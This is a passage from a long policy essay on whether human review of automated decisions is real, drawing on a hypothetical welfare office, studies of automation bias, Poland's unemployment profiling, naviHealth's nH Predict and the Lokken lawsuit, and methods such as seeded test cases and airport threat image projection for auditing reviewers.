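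Explanations slightly raised participants' accuracy in the used-car experiment, but didn't make them better at overriding wrong advice. Accuracy rose because the explanations led participants to agree more often with the AI, which was more accurate than they were. A deployer could report such a result as an improvement in human review, even though accepting every output would have been more accurate.

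Quotations from the original documents look more useful, because a reviewer can check them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where companies that buy old debts ask for judgments against people who have not responded to their lawsuits. The researchers estimate that court attorneys spend four minutes checking each case against over a dozen requirements. The sample files averaged about 55 pages. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. In another comparison, trained law students applying the researchers' guidelines averaged 14.1 minutes per case.

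The researchers built an assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each legal requirement in turn and gives a short reason, with quotations that the reviewer can open on the original page. In a trial, 66 law students spent up to ten minutes reviewing each case, either with or without the assistant. Those with it were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

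This is encouraging for a welfare office, whose reviewers also have to find a few facts in a long file. But the trial did not test an assistant without quotations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the quotations. Both groups also worked from an explicit list of requirements, and even the students without the assistant rejected more defective cases than the court had. The list may have helped them, which would support showing reviewers the rule.

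If the assistant never retrieves the page that defeats the claim, every quotation on the screen can be accurate and the recommendation can still be wrong. Reviewers therefore need the whole file as well as the extracts. Citations also help only people who open them. The dermatologists who thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. Colorado's ban on AI help seems to rule out this kind of assistant in a review that someone has requested.

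### Deciding before seeing the output

Another approach is to make reviewers think before they can agree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click to request the advice, or give their own answer first.

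When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three slower designs. The slower designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the slower designs removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was almost the same with the slower designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). The three slower designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first is better than waiting.

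The benefit took participants more effort, and they found the slower designs more complex. They also tended to like and trust the system more when they did worse on the cases it got wrong, so a manager who chose the screen reviewers liked most could easily pick the one on which they catch the fewest errors. The slower designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

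In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when experts see an AI's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, while the other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to report a finding that the AI had flagged (65% against 71%).

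On the findings that experts rarely dispute, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw everything at once. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% against 96%. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. Deciding first took no longer overall, but these radiologists rated the AI as less useful. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept their own view in about 95% of the cases where the AI's output differed from it.

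If the same differences held in the welfare office, having reviewers decide before seeing the output would prevent 48 wrongful suspensions a month but lead them to cancel 216 more correct flags. At $1,000 per wrongful suspension and $200 per cancelled correct flag, this would avoid $48,000 of harm and cause $43,200, so the case for deciding first is not decisive. The office might do better because a payslip is easier to read correctly than an X-ray, but it should also give reviewers a reason to consider the output once they see it.

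*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also supports keeping the two judgements separate. It reports that combining independent human and AI judgements gives more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. Separate judgements also leave a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the output, which a signature alone can't provide.

### Trade secrets and overload

A developer may object, as SCHUFA did, that the principal factors are trade secrets. But a reviewer needs to know only what the system counted in this case and how it led to the output, not the source code or the weight of every variable. A stronger objection is that thousands of such explanations could together reveal how a fraud check works and help cheats avoid it. That is a good reason to limit what the office publishes, but a weaker one for keeping the factors from reviewers, who already handle confidential files and can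 sign a confidentiality agreement.

The office also controls most of the seven items itself. It has the documents and the rules, it can ask the claimant for her account, and it can measure error rates without the developer's help. If the developer still refuses to reveal the factors, reviewers should decide from the evidence and give the output no weight. If the office can't work that way, it should buy a different system.

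Giving reviewers too much information is the harder problem. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County could consult hundreds of pieces of administrative data about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the county introduced its risk score partly because workers struggled to use so much data systematically. Longer displays can also hide mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. People missed small but important errors when the screen listed the steps with summaries in between. A new display that focused on the steps gave them useful context, but could make them feel justified in relying on the agent too much.

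Reviewers often ask for more information. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They wanted to see the AI's confidence, its accuracy and the passages that had decided each mark, but they also wanted a clearer idea of their job. Some groups left out a button for accepting each answer, so that graders would focus on the doubtful ones. That may suit someone supervising a grading system, but a welfare reviewer has to decide every case.

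The best way to avoid overloading reviewers is to show them only information that could change the decision at hand. They should learn the system's general purpose in training, but the screen should tell them about a known problem with back pay when the case involves back pay. The screen can list documents by name for the reviewer to open. The system should not choose which documents to list, because it would tend to pick the records it had already used.

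### A review screen and record for the welfare office

The welfare office could fit all this on one page with three stages. The reviewer completes the first stage before the software shows the second, and the entries become the record of the review.

| Stage | Field | Entry in the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | Question and rule | Did countable earnings exceed $1,500? Exclude pay for work done before the claim |
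| | Documents, with origin and date | Wage record (employer's payroll report); payslip (claimant); claim form (claimant) |
| | Claimant's account | "My employer paid me late for work I did before I claimed", by phone, with date |
| | Missing evidence | None; otherwise the reviewer requests it and the payment continues |
| | Reviewer's finding | Countable earnings $900; continue payment |
| | Deciding evidence | Payslip, back-pay line |
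| 2. Output | Recommendation and factors | Suspend; system counted $2,600 |
| | Uncertainty | Name on the wage record matches hers; address doesn't |
| | Relevant limit | Wage data don't show when the person did the work |
| | Error rate on similar cases | 15 of 100, with the date of the check |
| 3. Decision | Reason for any difference | System counted $1,700 of back pay |
| | Change to first finding | None; otherwise the fact or rule the reviewer had missed |
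| | Final decision | Cancel flag; continue payment |
| | Automatic record | Reviewer, documents opened, times, versions of the system and the rule |

The office can't hide the output completely, because its reviewers know that every case in the queue was flagged. This is why reviewers have to give an amount in the first stage. They can guess "suspend" from seeing a case in the queue, but they have to read the payslip to arrive at $900.

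The third stage is meant to correct the opposite fault, making too little use of the system's answer, as the veterinary radiologists did when they barely used the AI's results. The reviewer has to find the reason for any difference between their answer and the system's before closing the case. A reviewer who had overlooked a second employer would notice it at this stage. A reviewer who switches to the system's answer has to name the fact that changed their mind, so "the system disagreed" is not enough.

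Filling in the page should add little to the times the office measured earlier, because those already allow 20 minutes to decide a back-pay case unaided and four to check the output and write down the reasons. Phoning the claimant could take longer, and the office should measure that too. At 3.6 minutes a case, most reviewers would only have time to open the documents.

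## When is a reviewer free to disagree with the system?

A welfare reviewer who has read the payslip and worked out that the woman's countable earnings were $900 still has to cancel the flag. The software may let any of the six reviewers do this with one click. But if cancelling means filling in a form, explaining the decision to a manager and falling behind on other cases, and confirming doesn't, reviewers will sometimes confirm flags they believe are wrong. Their freedom to disagree depends on how much work and trouble an override causes them, as well as on their formal power to make one. Most laws on human review deal only with that formal power, though the EU's Platform Work Directive also protects reviewers from dismissal and discipline.

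### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three categories, or profiles, that determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. According to GISWatch, an annual report on technology and human rights, the system scored each entry from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign a profile. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile had the least chance of getting help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* notes that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

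Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the scheme denied people a right of appeal, so they depended heavily on the clerk to correct a wrong profile. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that interviewed officials and unemployed people, urged the government to let people appeal.

Clerks could change the computed profile, but they reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. If the welfare reviewers overrode flags that rarely, they would cancel fewer than 120 a month and catch less than 10% of the 1,200 wrong ones. We can't say how many mistakes the Polish clerks let through without an error rate for their system. Still, it is hard to believe they agreed with 99% of the profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their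 daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

Researchers' explanations include a lack of time to reconsider the result, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the last resembles automation bias. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, notes that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limitations, and finds that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology all shaped how clerks oversaw the profiling. Training clerks to be more sceptical would do little about a supervisor who disliked changes to the result.

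The override figure may also understate how often clerks disagreed with the system. One interview question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 set answers. A clerk who expected a bad profile could have avoided the need for an override by picking a different answer. Doing so might have helped the jobseeker, but the records would not have shown that anything was wrong with the system.

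The scheme ended because of a constitutional challenge, not because clerks were reluctant to override the tool. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the scheme to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have decided which data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and job centres stopped using the system the following year.

### naviHealth's targets

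Staff at naviHealth reportedly had a numerical target for agreeing with the company's program, nH Predict. The program compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts when the patient will be ready to leave a nursing home. naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought the company in 2020.

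The health news outlet STAT investigated the program in 2023, and its first article appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. One patient, 85-year-old Frances Walter, had a shattered shoulder, and nH Predict estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited this estimate to assert that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. On the 17th day, her insurer, naviHealth client Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although she could not dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found she was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment.

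STAT later obtained documents about naviHealth's targets for its case managers. According to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database, the company told them to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One case manager, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

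In its own summary, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT calls the 1% target an "overall target", so it may have applied to the average across many patients rather than to each one. Even an average would have left little room. For 100 patients with a predicted stay of 16.6 days each, a 1% margin is 16.6 days in total. One patient like Walter, who needed three more weeks, would exceed that. If everyone else were ready to leave on the predicted day, the case manager could meet the target only by sending somebody home early.

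UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for planning care and is not used to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that those decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. That could be true of the final decision, but it does not address the reported targets, because a case manager who has to match the prediction has good reason not to ask for a longer stay.

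### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

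Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth honored its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The surviving claims against Cigna rest on a similar promise.

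In the same order, the magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions and how much it expected to save. It must also show how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. It doesn't have to hand over the source code. The personnel documents matter more than the code for judging whether staff were free to disagree, because the code can't show what happened to a case manager who missed the target.

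UnitedHealth told the court that the plaintiffs' questions rest on a "faulty premise" about how it uses nH Predict. It denied nearly all of their allegations again in September, in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The judge had just let it add a "filed-rate" defence, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). This defence generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved, and it matters because the plaintiffs claim, among other things, that they overpaid for their insurance. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) had argued that UnitedHealth could have raised the defence years earlier.

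The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced anyone's judgement, or whether the case can proceed as a class action. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. The docket kept by Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September, so these dates may have changed.

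### Why reviewers go along with outputs they doubt

Paperwork is the simplest deterrent to disagreeing with the system. Suppose the welfare office required a 12-minute form for every cancelled flag and nothing for a confirmed one. Cancelling all 1,200 wrong flags would take 240 hours, a third of the reviewers' time, and leave them 2.4 minutes to read each case instead of 3.6. A reviewer who confirmed wrong flags to avoid the form would look more productive than one who cancelled them.

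A target tied to the output can do more damage because even a correct override counts as a failure. If the office told reviewers to cancel no more than 3% of flags, they could cancel only 360 a month. A reviewer who had reached the limit would have to either miss the target or suspend the woman with the back pay, whatever her payslip showed.

Fear of blame can discourage reviewers from disagreeing even when no rule does, because some mistakes are much more likely to come to light than others. The Lokken complaint alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of the denials, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. (This is the source of the "90% error rate" often quoted online, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower.) At that rate of appeal, a case manager who wrongly followed the prediction would face an appeal in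 about two of every thousand cases, while any departure from the prediction would show up in the next set of figures.

A welfare example shows how far this could distort a reviewer's judgement. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a flag is wrong. On the earlier figures, a wrongful suspension does $1,000 of harm and a wrongly continued payment does $200, so cancelling the flag does less expected harm when 1000*p* > 200(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 17%. Now suppose the reviewer cares only about avoiding blame, and every discovered mistake brings the same blame. Suppose also that the office discovers half of all wrongly cancelled flags, because it rechecks cancellations, but only the 5% of wrongful suspensions that people appeal. Cancelling is then safer for the reviewer only when 0.05*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 91%, so this reviewer would confirm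 a flag they thought was 80% likely to be wrong.

Few reviewers are that cynical, but they all face pressure in the same direction. Its influence would also be hard to detect, since a reviewer can honestly describe the choice as being careful with public money.

A reviewer who needs a superior's consent to disagree has to persuade another person, often one who has not read the file. Spending five minutes on each of the 1,200 wrong flags would take the welfare manager 100 hours a month. A busy manager might let the requests pile up, and reviewers would soon learn which cases were not worth sending. Needing consent doesn't always deter reviewers, since the call screeners in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

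An override can also come too late. Dolores Millam, another patient in STAT's reporting, could not put weight on her broken leg when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home, a few days after the date nH Predict had given. Her family kept her there anyway, and the bill had reached almost $40,000 by the time a judge ordered full payment. A family without that much money might have had to take her home months earlier.

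The same could happen in the welfare office if the system stopped payments overnight and reviewers saw the cases a week later. A reviewer who disagreed would have to ask the finance department for a new payment and perhaps have a debt letter withdrawn, while confirming the suspension would take no further work.

### What a reviewer's authority should include

The office can change most of these conditions. Its specification of authority would contain six provisions:

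- Reviewers can cancel a flag without anyone's consent, and the cancellation goes straight to the payment system. If the office wants second opinions, it takes them on confirmed flags as well.
- Reviewers give equally detailed reasons for confirming and cancelling. The review page described earlier asks for an extra line when the reviewer and the system differ, so the office should ask for a matching line when they agree, such as the fact that rules out back pay.
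- Nobody disciplines, ranks or pays reviewers by how often they agree with the system. Managers can act on mistakes, but only after someone has reread the evidence, and they treat a wrongful suspension at least as seriously as a wrongly continued payment.
- Reviewers report to somebody who does not gain from suspensions. naviHealth's sales pitch offered insurers a share in the savings from managing patients' care, and a welfare unit with a savings target would have a similar interest.
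- The payment continues until the reviewer decides, including while they wait for a document.
- Reviewers can report a repeated fault to someone with the power to change the system, who has to answer by a fixed date.

Protection from discipline is probably the hardest to enforce, because an employer can usually find another reason to discipline a reviewer. Lynch said that naviHealth fired her for late paperwork as well as for missing the target, and a more careful employer would have mentioned only the paperwork. The welfare office could require someone outside the reviewer's chain of command to approve any discipline, after checking how the office treated colleagues who were equally late but overrode the system less often.

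Continuing payments during review would probably cost the most, since 90% of the flags are correct. The office would recover most of the money later. If it did not, or if reviews took months, the office might need an exception for cases with strong evidence of fraud, but a person should decide when to use it.

### Whether free overrides bring back inconsistency and prejudice

Organisations often adopt these systems because people are inconsistent. Two reviewers can treat identical payslips differently, and a prejudiced reviewer may look hard for the system's mistakes only when the claimant resembles them. Insurers also have a fair reason to question long stays because, as STAT noted, nursing homes had profited for decades by keeping patients as long as possible.

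Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia who saw a risk score when sentencing people for felonies but were free to depart from it. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend and so tend to score higher.

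The objection is right that the judges' freedom weakened the tool, but their departures from it weren't necessarily mistakes. The score predicted reoffending, whereas a judge also has to consider how much blame someone deserves, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A welfare reviewer has less room for such reasons because the rules on earnings don't allow for sympathy. The office can therefore limit the grounds for an override by requiring reviewers to cite a fact from the case and the rule that makes it relevant. This controls inconsistency better than making every override difficult, which deters good overrides as well as bad ones.

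Following the system more closely wouldn't remove prejudice either. Racial disparities in the Allegheny screeners' decisions were smaller than those the tool would have produced alone. In the European Commission's experiment, recruiters and lenders favoured men only when they saw a biased model's grades. It takes measurement in each office to tell whether the system or its reviewers are more prejudiced.

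The office can measure how often each reviewer disagrees with the system because overrides leave records. If it assigns flags at random, all six reviewers will get a similar mix. If one then cancels 240 of 2,000 flags and another cancels only 60, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and a colleague could re-decide a sample of both reviewers' cases without seeing the original decisions.

The sample has to include confirmed flags. Suppose a reviewer cancels 12% of flags for claimants of one nationality and 6% for another. The system may make more mistakes about the first group, or the reviewer may be overlooking mistakes about the second. If the reviewer is overlooking mistakes, every cancellation could still be correct, and the unfairness would be entirely in the flags they confirmed. An audit of overrides alone would miss this. It would also give reviewers another reason not to override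 the system, because only their overrides would be checked.

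## How can an outsider test whether a review is real?

The welfare office can recheck its reviewers' work because it holds the files. A regulator, a court or a claimant's lawyer usually starts with much less, perhaps only the override rate, which is simple to count but can easily be misread.

### What an override rate can show

If the office reports that its reviewers override 2% of its 12,000 flags, they cancel 240. Since 10% of the flags, or 1,200, are wrong, the reviewers catch at most 20% of the wrong flags. A 2% override rate would mean the review was perfect only if 2% of the flags were wrong and the reviewers cancelled exactly those.

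The true catch rate is probably lower, because some cancellations will be mistakes. If *r* is the override rate and *e*, *c* and *w* are again the share of wrong outputs, the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, then:

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

The catch rate therefore can't exceed *r*/*e*. If the reviewers cancel 1% of the correct flags, those mistakes account for 108 of the 240 cancellations and the catch rate falls to 11%. If they choose the 240 cancellations at random, it falls to 2%.

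A high override rate isn't much more reassuring, since reviewers who overrode 9.5% of flags in the earlier example still missed half the errors. An outsider therefore also needs the system's error rate, which experienced staff can estimate by deciding a random sample of flags from the primary evidence. If 10% of flags were wrong, a sample of 600 would contain about 60 errors, and the tester could look up how many of them the reviewers caught. It would be hard to find a better test, but staff need an average of 14.4 minutes to decide a case unaided, so the sample would take them 144 hours. If only 1% of flags were wrong, they would have to decide about 6,000 to find 60 errors.

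### Building and placing seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a case with a known wrong output that a tester places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch the error. The tester doesn't have to search for real errors, but the planted ones have to resemble them.

The tester starts with closed cases in which an appeal or a recheck showed that the flag was wrong. They copy each file in full, change the name, address and account details consistently, and ask two experienced caseworkers to confirm that the evidence supports only one answer. Altering one figure in a sound file is riskier, because a changed wage may contradict a tax deduction elsewhere in the file and reveal the test.

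Some test cases should have information missing, such as a payslip that the reviewer has to request. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, but a test that only inserts mistakes can't show whether they do.

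The tester then spreads the cases at random across all six reviewers and the whole month. Sixty seeded cases would make up 0.5% of the queue and take 3.6 of the reviewers' 720 hours at their present pace. The reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.

Seeding can distort the result if real errors are very rare, because people miss more targets when there are fewer to find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer was enough to raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more, mainly because people demanded stronger evidence before reporting a target. Sixty seeded errors would hardly matter in a queue that already has 1,200, but in a queue with only 12 they would make errors six times as common, and the reviewers might do better during the test than they normally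 would.

### Keeping the test from harming anyone

The tester should never plant an error in a real claimant's live case, because a reviewer who missed it would stop that person's money. A copied case needs a hidden marker that blocks any payment change, letter or debt notice, and the office should check that the marker works before the first test. Reviewers may also want to phone the claimant, so the tester has to supply a number and someone to answer as the claimant.

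Test cases with invented claimants take a few hours of reviewers' time away from real claimants. The office should add those hours to its staffing and leave the test cases out of any count of work done.

### Scoring 60 cases

Before the test begins, the tester writes down what counts as catching an error. The reviewer should have to reach the right outcome and give a reason that the file supports. Cancelling the flag should not be enough by itself, since a reviewer might cancel the woman's flag because her address looked wrong and never notice the back pay.

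If the reviewers catch 45 of the 60, the catch rate is 75%. Another 60 cases might have gone differently, so the tester should also report a 95% interval. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson method gives:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for the catch rate here is about 63% to 84%. If reviewers catch that share of the month's 1,200 wrong flags, between 190 and 450 people wrongly lose their payments. Four times as many test cases with the same catch rate would narrow the interval to between 69% and 80%.

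The interval allows only for chance, not for test cases that are easier than real errors or that mix error types in different proportions. Suppose the tester had used 30 false wage records and 30 misreadings of true ones, and the reviewers caught 18 and 27 of them. The total is still 45 of 60, or 75%, but false records caused 70% of this office's real errors. Weighting the results to match gives a catch rate of 69%.

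Sixty seeded cases are enough to estimate the office's catch rate but not each reviewer's. Each reviewer gets only ten, and one who catches eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. But a tester needs very few cases to expose a review that is purely a formality. If reviewers caught half of all errors, they would have about a one in a thousand chance of missing ten seeded cases in a row.

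### Correct cases that look wrong

A reviewer who cancelled every flag would get a perfect score on the seeded cases, so the tester also needs control cases, where the flag is correct but the file contains a persuasive but wrong reason to cancel it. In one, the payslip might include back pay, as the woman's did, but for work the claimant did *after* claiming, so it counts towards the limit. Another might include a letter about rent arrears that is moving but irrelevant to the rule.

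Reviewers who cancel 45 of 60 wrong flags have a catch rate of 75%, but if they also cancel 45 of 60 control cases, where the flag is correct, they have shown no ability to tell the two apart. If they cancel only 6 of the control cases, they are plainly using the evidence. That 10% rate would overstate how often they cancel ordinary correct flags, because the tester chose control cases designed to mislead. Rechecking a sample of real cancellations gives a fairer figure.

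Control cases also deal with reviewers who recognise a test. If every test case were a wrong flag, spotting one would reveal the answer.

Medical research shows why a tester should measure both missed problems and false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked volunteers to search images for shapes resembling tumours. In one condition, one person instead of two read each image, and the researchers raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44% by adding images known to contain one. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more of the real targets but also reported more that weren't there, so their ability to tell whether a target was present stayed about the same. The method would have looked successful if Chen and Howe had counted only the targets people found. They had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided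 against recommending one.

### False threat images in airport baggage

Airports have tested human reviewers this way for years. While security officers screen passengers' bags, software inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was one it had inserted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the added image. At many European airports, officers who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

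Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, covering 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The software was set to insert a false threat into 2.9% of images. The researchers compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the officers. Officers with higher scores also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. This is good evidence that seeded cases measure something real. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected threats, so a score of 90% doesn't mean an officer would find 90% of actual weapons.

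About 100 tests per officer were enough for a rough comparison between officers, as long as the images were hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend a more reliable score when the result has consequences for the person, and that took 214 tests on average. At ten seeded cases a month, a welfare reviewer would reach 100 in ten months and 214 in almost two years. (The numbers depend on how much the staff differ from one another, so an office would have to calculate its own.)

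The tests also distinguished less well between good and very good officers as the average score rose towards 90%. The officers may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport said it had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The researchers couldn't tell which. They also couldn't measure false alarms, because the system didn't separate mistaken suspicions from bags that officers stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

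Officers can sometimes recognise a projected threat because it looks artificial, for instance when a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 images and found that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. One common flaw is a threat that lies at an odd angle to everything else. After a later experiment with 83 officers, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger estimated in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The flaws made the test somewhat too easy, but it was still useful.

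The results can show when officers fail as well as how often. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security screening, described a study in which screening officers with a heavy workload detected fewer threats after only ten minutes. The welfare office could similarly compare catch rates by hour of the day, or before and after a rise in caseload.

Seeding may also make people better at the task. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real Ts, with no more false alarms, when the researchers added trials that contained a T and gave feedback on them. When there were two possible targets, T and O, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the added trials. If this holds for paperwork, a welfare office that seeded only back-pay cases might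 make its reviewers better only at catching back-pay errors. Its published catch rate would then be a poor guide to how well they catch the kinds of error it had never seeded.

### The ICO's "mystery shopping"

The British regulator, the ICO, has suggested something similar for automated decisions. The "options to consider" in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, include mystery shopping exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this means the tester provides the misleading information after the reviewer has disagreed. After a welfare reviewer cancelled a flag, for example, the tester might send a false note saying that the employer had confirmed the wages, then see whether the reviewer went back to the payslip or gave in.

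That would be a useful test of whether reviewers stand by a correct override. But it would miss the reviewers who cause the most concern, because someone who never disagrees would never receive the note. The ICO may have meant seeded cases but worded the suggestion loosely. An office that follows it should use both tests.

The toolkit's firmer expectations include logging overrides with reasons, documenting a plan for testing the system's accuracy, and reporting the test results to senior management. The plan should state the sample size, the target and the tolerance for error. The office could use the same kind of plan to test its reviewers.

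### Logs, reasons, second opinions and appeals

Most outsiders will have to work with the records a deployer already keeps. Time logs are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Even time actually spent reviewing may not make the review more accurate. Chen and Howe cite research in which forcing people to search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task.

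A log of which documents the reviewer opened is more specific. If the woman's reviewer confirmed her flag without opening the payslip, they almost certainly didn't know about the back pay, unless they had phoned her or seen a paper copy. If they did open it, they may still have overlooked the line showing the back pay.

Written reasons are useful when they name a fact that an outsider can check, such as "payslip shows $1,700 for work before the claim". A statement like "I have considered all the evidence" could appear in any file. An auditor can look for identical wording across hundreds of cases and compare a sample of reasons with the documents. However, a reviewer can accept the system's output first and look for a reason afterwards, and software can draft a convincing one in seconds. Even an accurate reason doesn't prove that the reviewer would have reacted to contrary evidence.

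An auditor could also have two people decide the same cases independently. If they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong, or the rule is too vague to apply consistently. Agreement proves much less, because two reviewers who each confirmed 98% of flags at random, without reading any, would agree 96% of the time. Careful reviewers can also miss the same things. Chen and Howe note earlier findings that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. A second reader can still help, as Litvak's AI systems caught far more errors together than any did alone, but an auditor can't learn from the agreement rate what both readers missed.

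Successful appeals show that particular decisions were wrong, and usually why, so they are also good material for seeded cases. But like the 90% figure in the Lokken complaint, they cover only the people who appealed. If the welfare reviewers catch 75% of wrong flags, the office wrongly suspends 300 people. If it also correctly suspends 10,260, and 5% of the first group and 1% of the second appeal, it gets about 118 appeals and loses 15. Its reversal rate is then 13%, although only about 3% of its suspensions were wrong. The 15 reversals also cover only one in twenty of the people it wrongly suspended. ProPublica described only one reversal at Cigna, which is too few to support any estimate.

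A low reversal rate on appeal can also mislead, because the appeal body may see the same incomplete file, or only people with hopeless cases may know how to appeal. To find out how often unchallenged decisions are wrong, an outsider has to recheck a random sample of them.

### Whether the control exists, operated and worked

Auditors have long separated the design of a control, its implementation and its effectiveness. A Mondaq article applies this to AI policies and points out that an approval record may not show what the reviewer saw or why they agreed. In the welfare office, the evidence would divide like this:

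| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The review exists | A written policy, trained reviewers, a button that cancels flags | Nobody uses the button |
| It operated this month | Documents opened, reasons, cancellations | Reviewers read the files and missed the errors |
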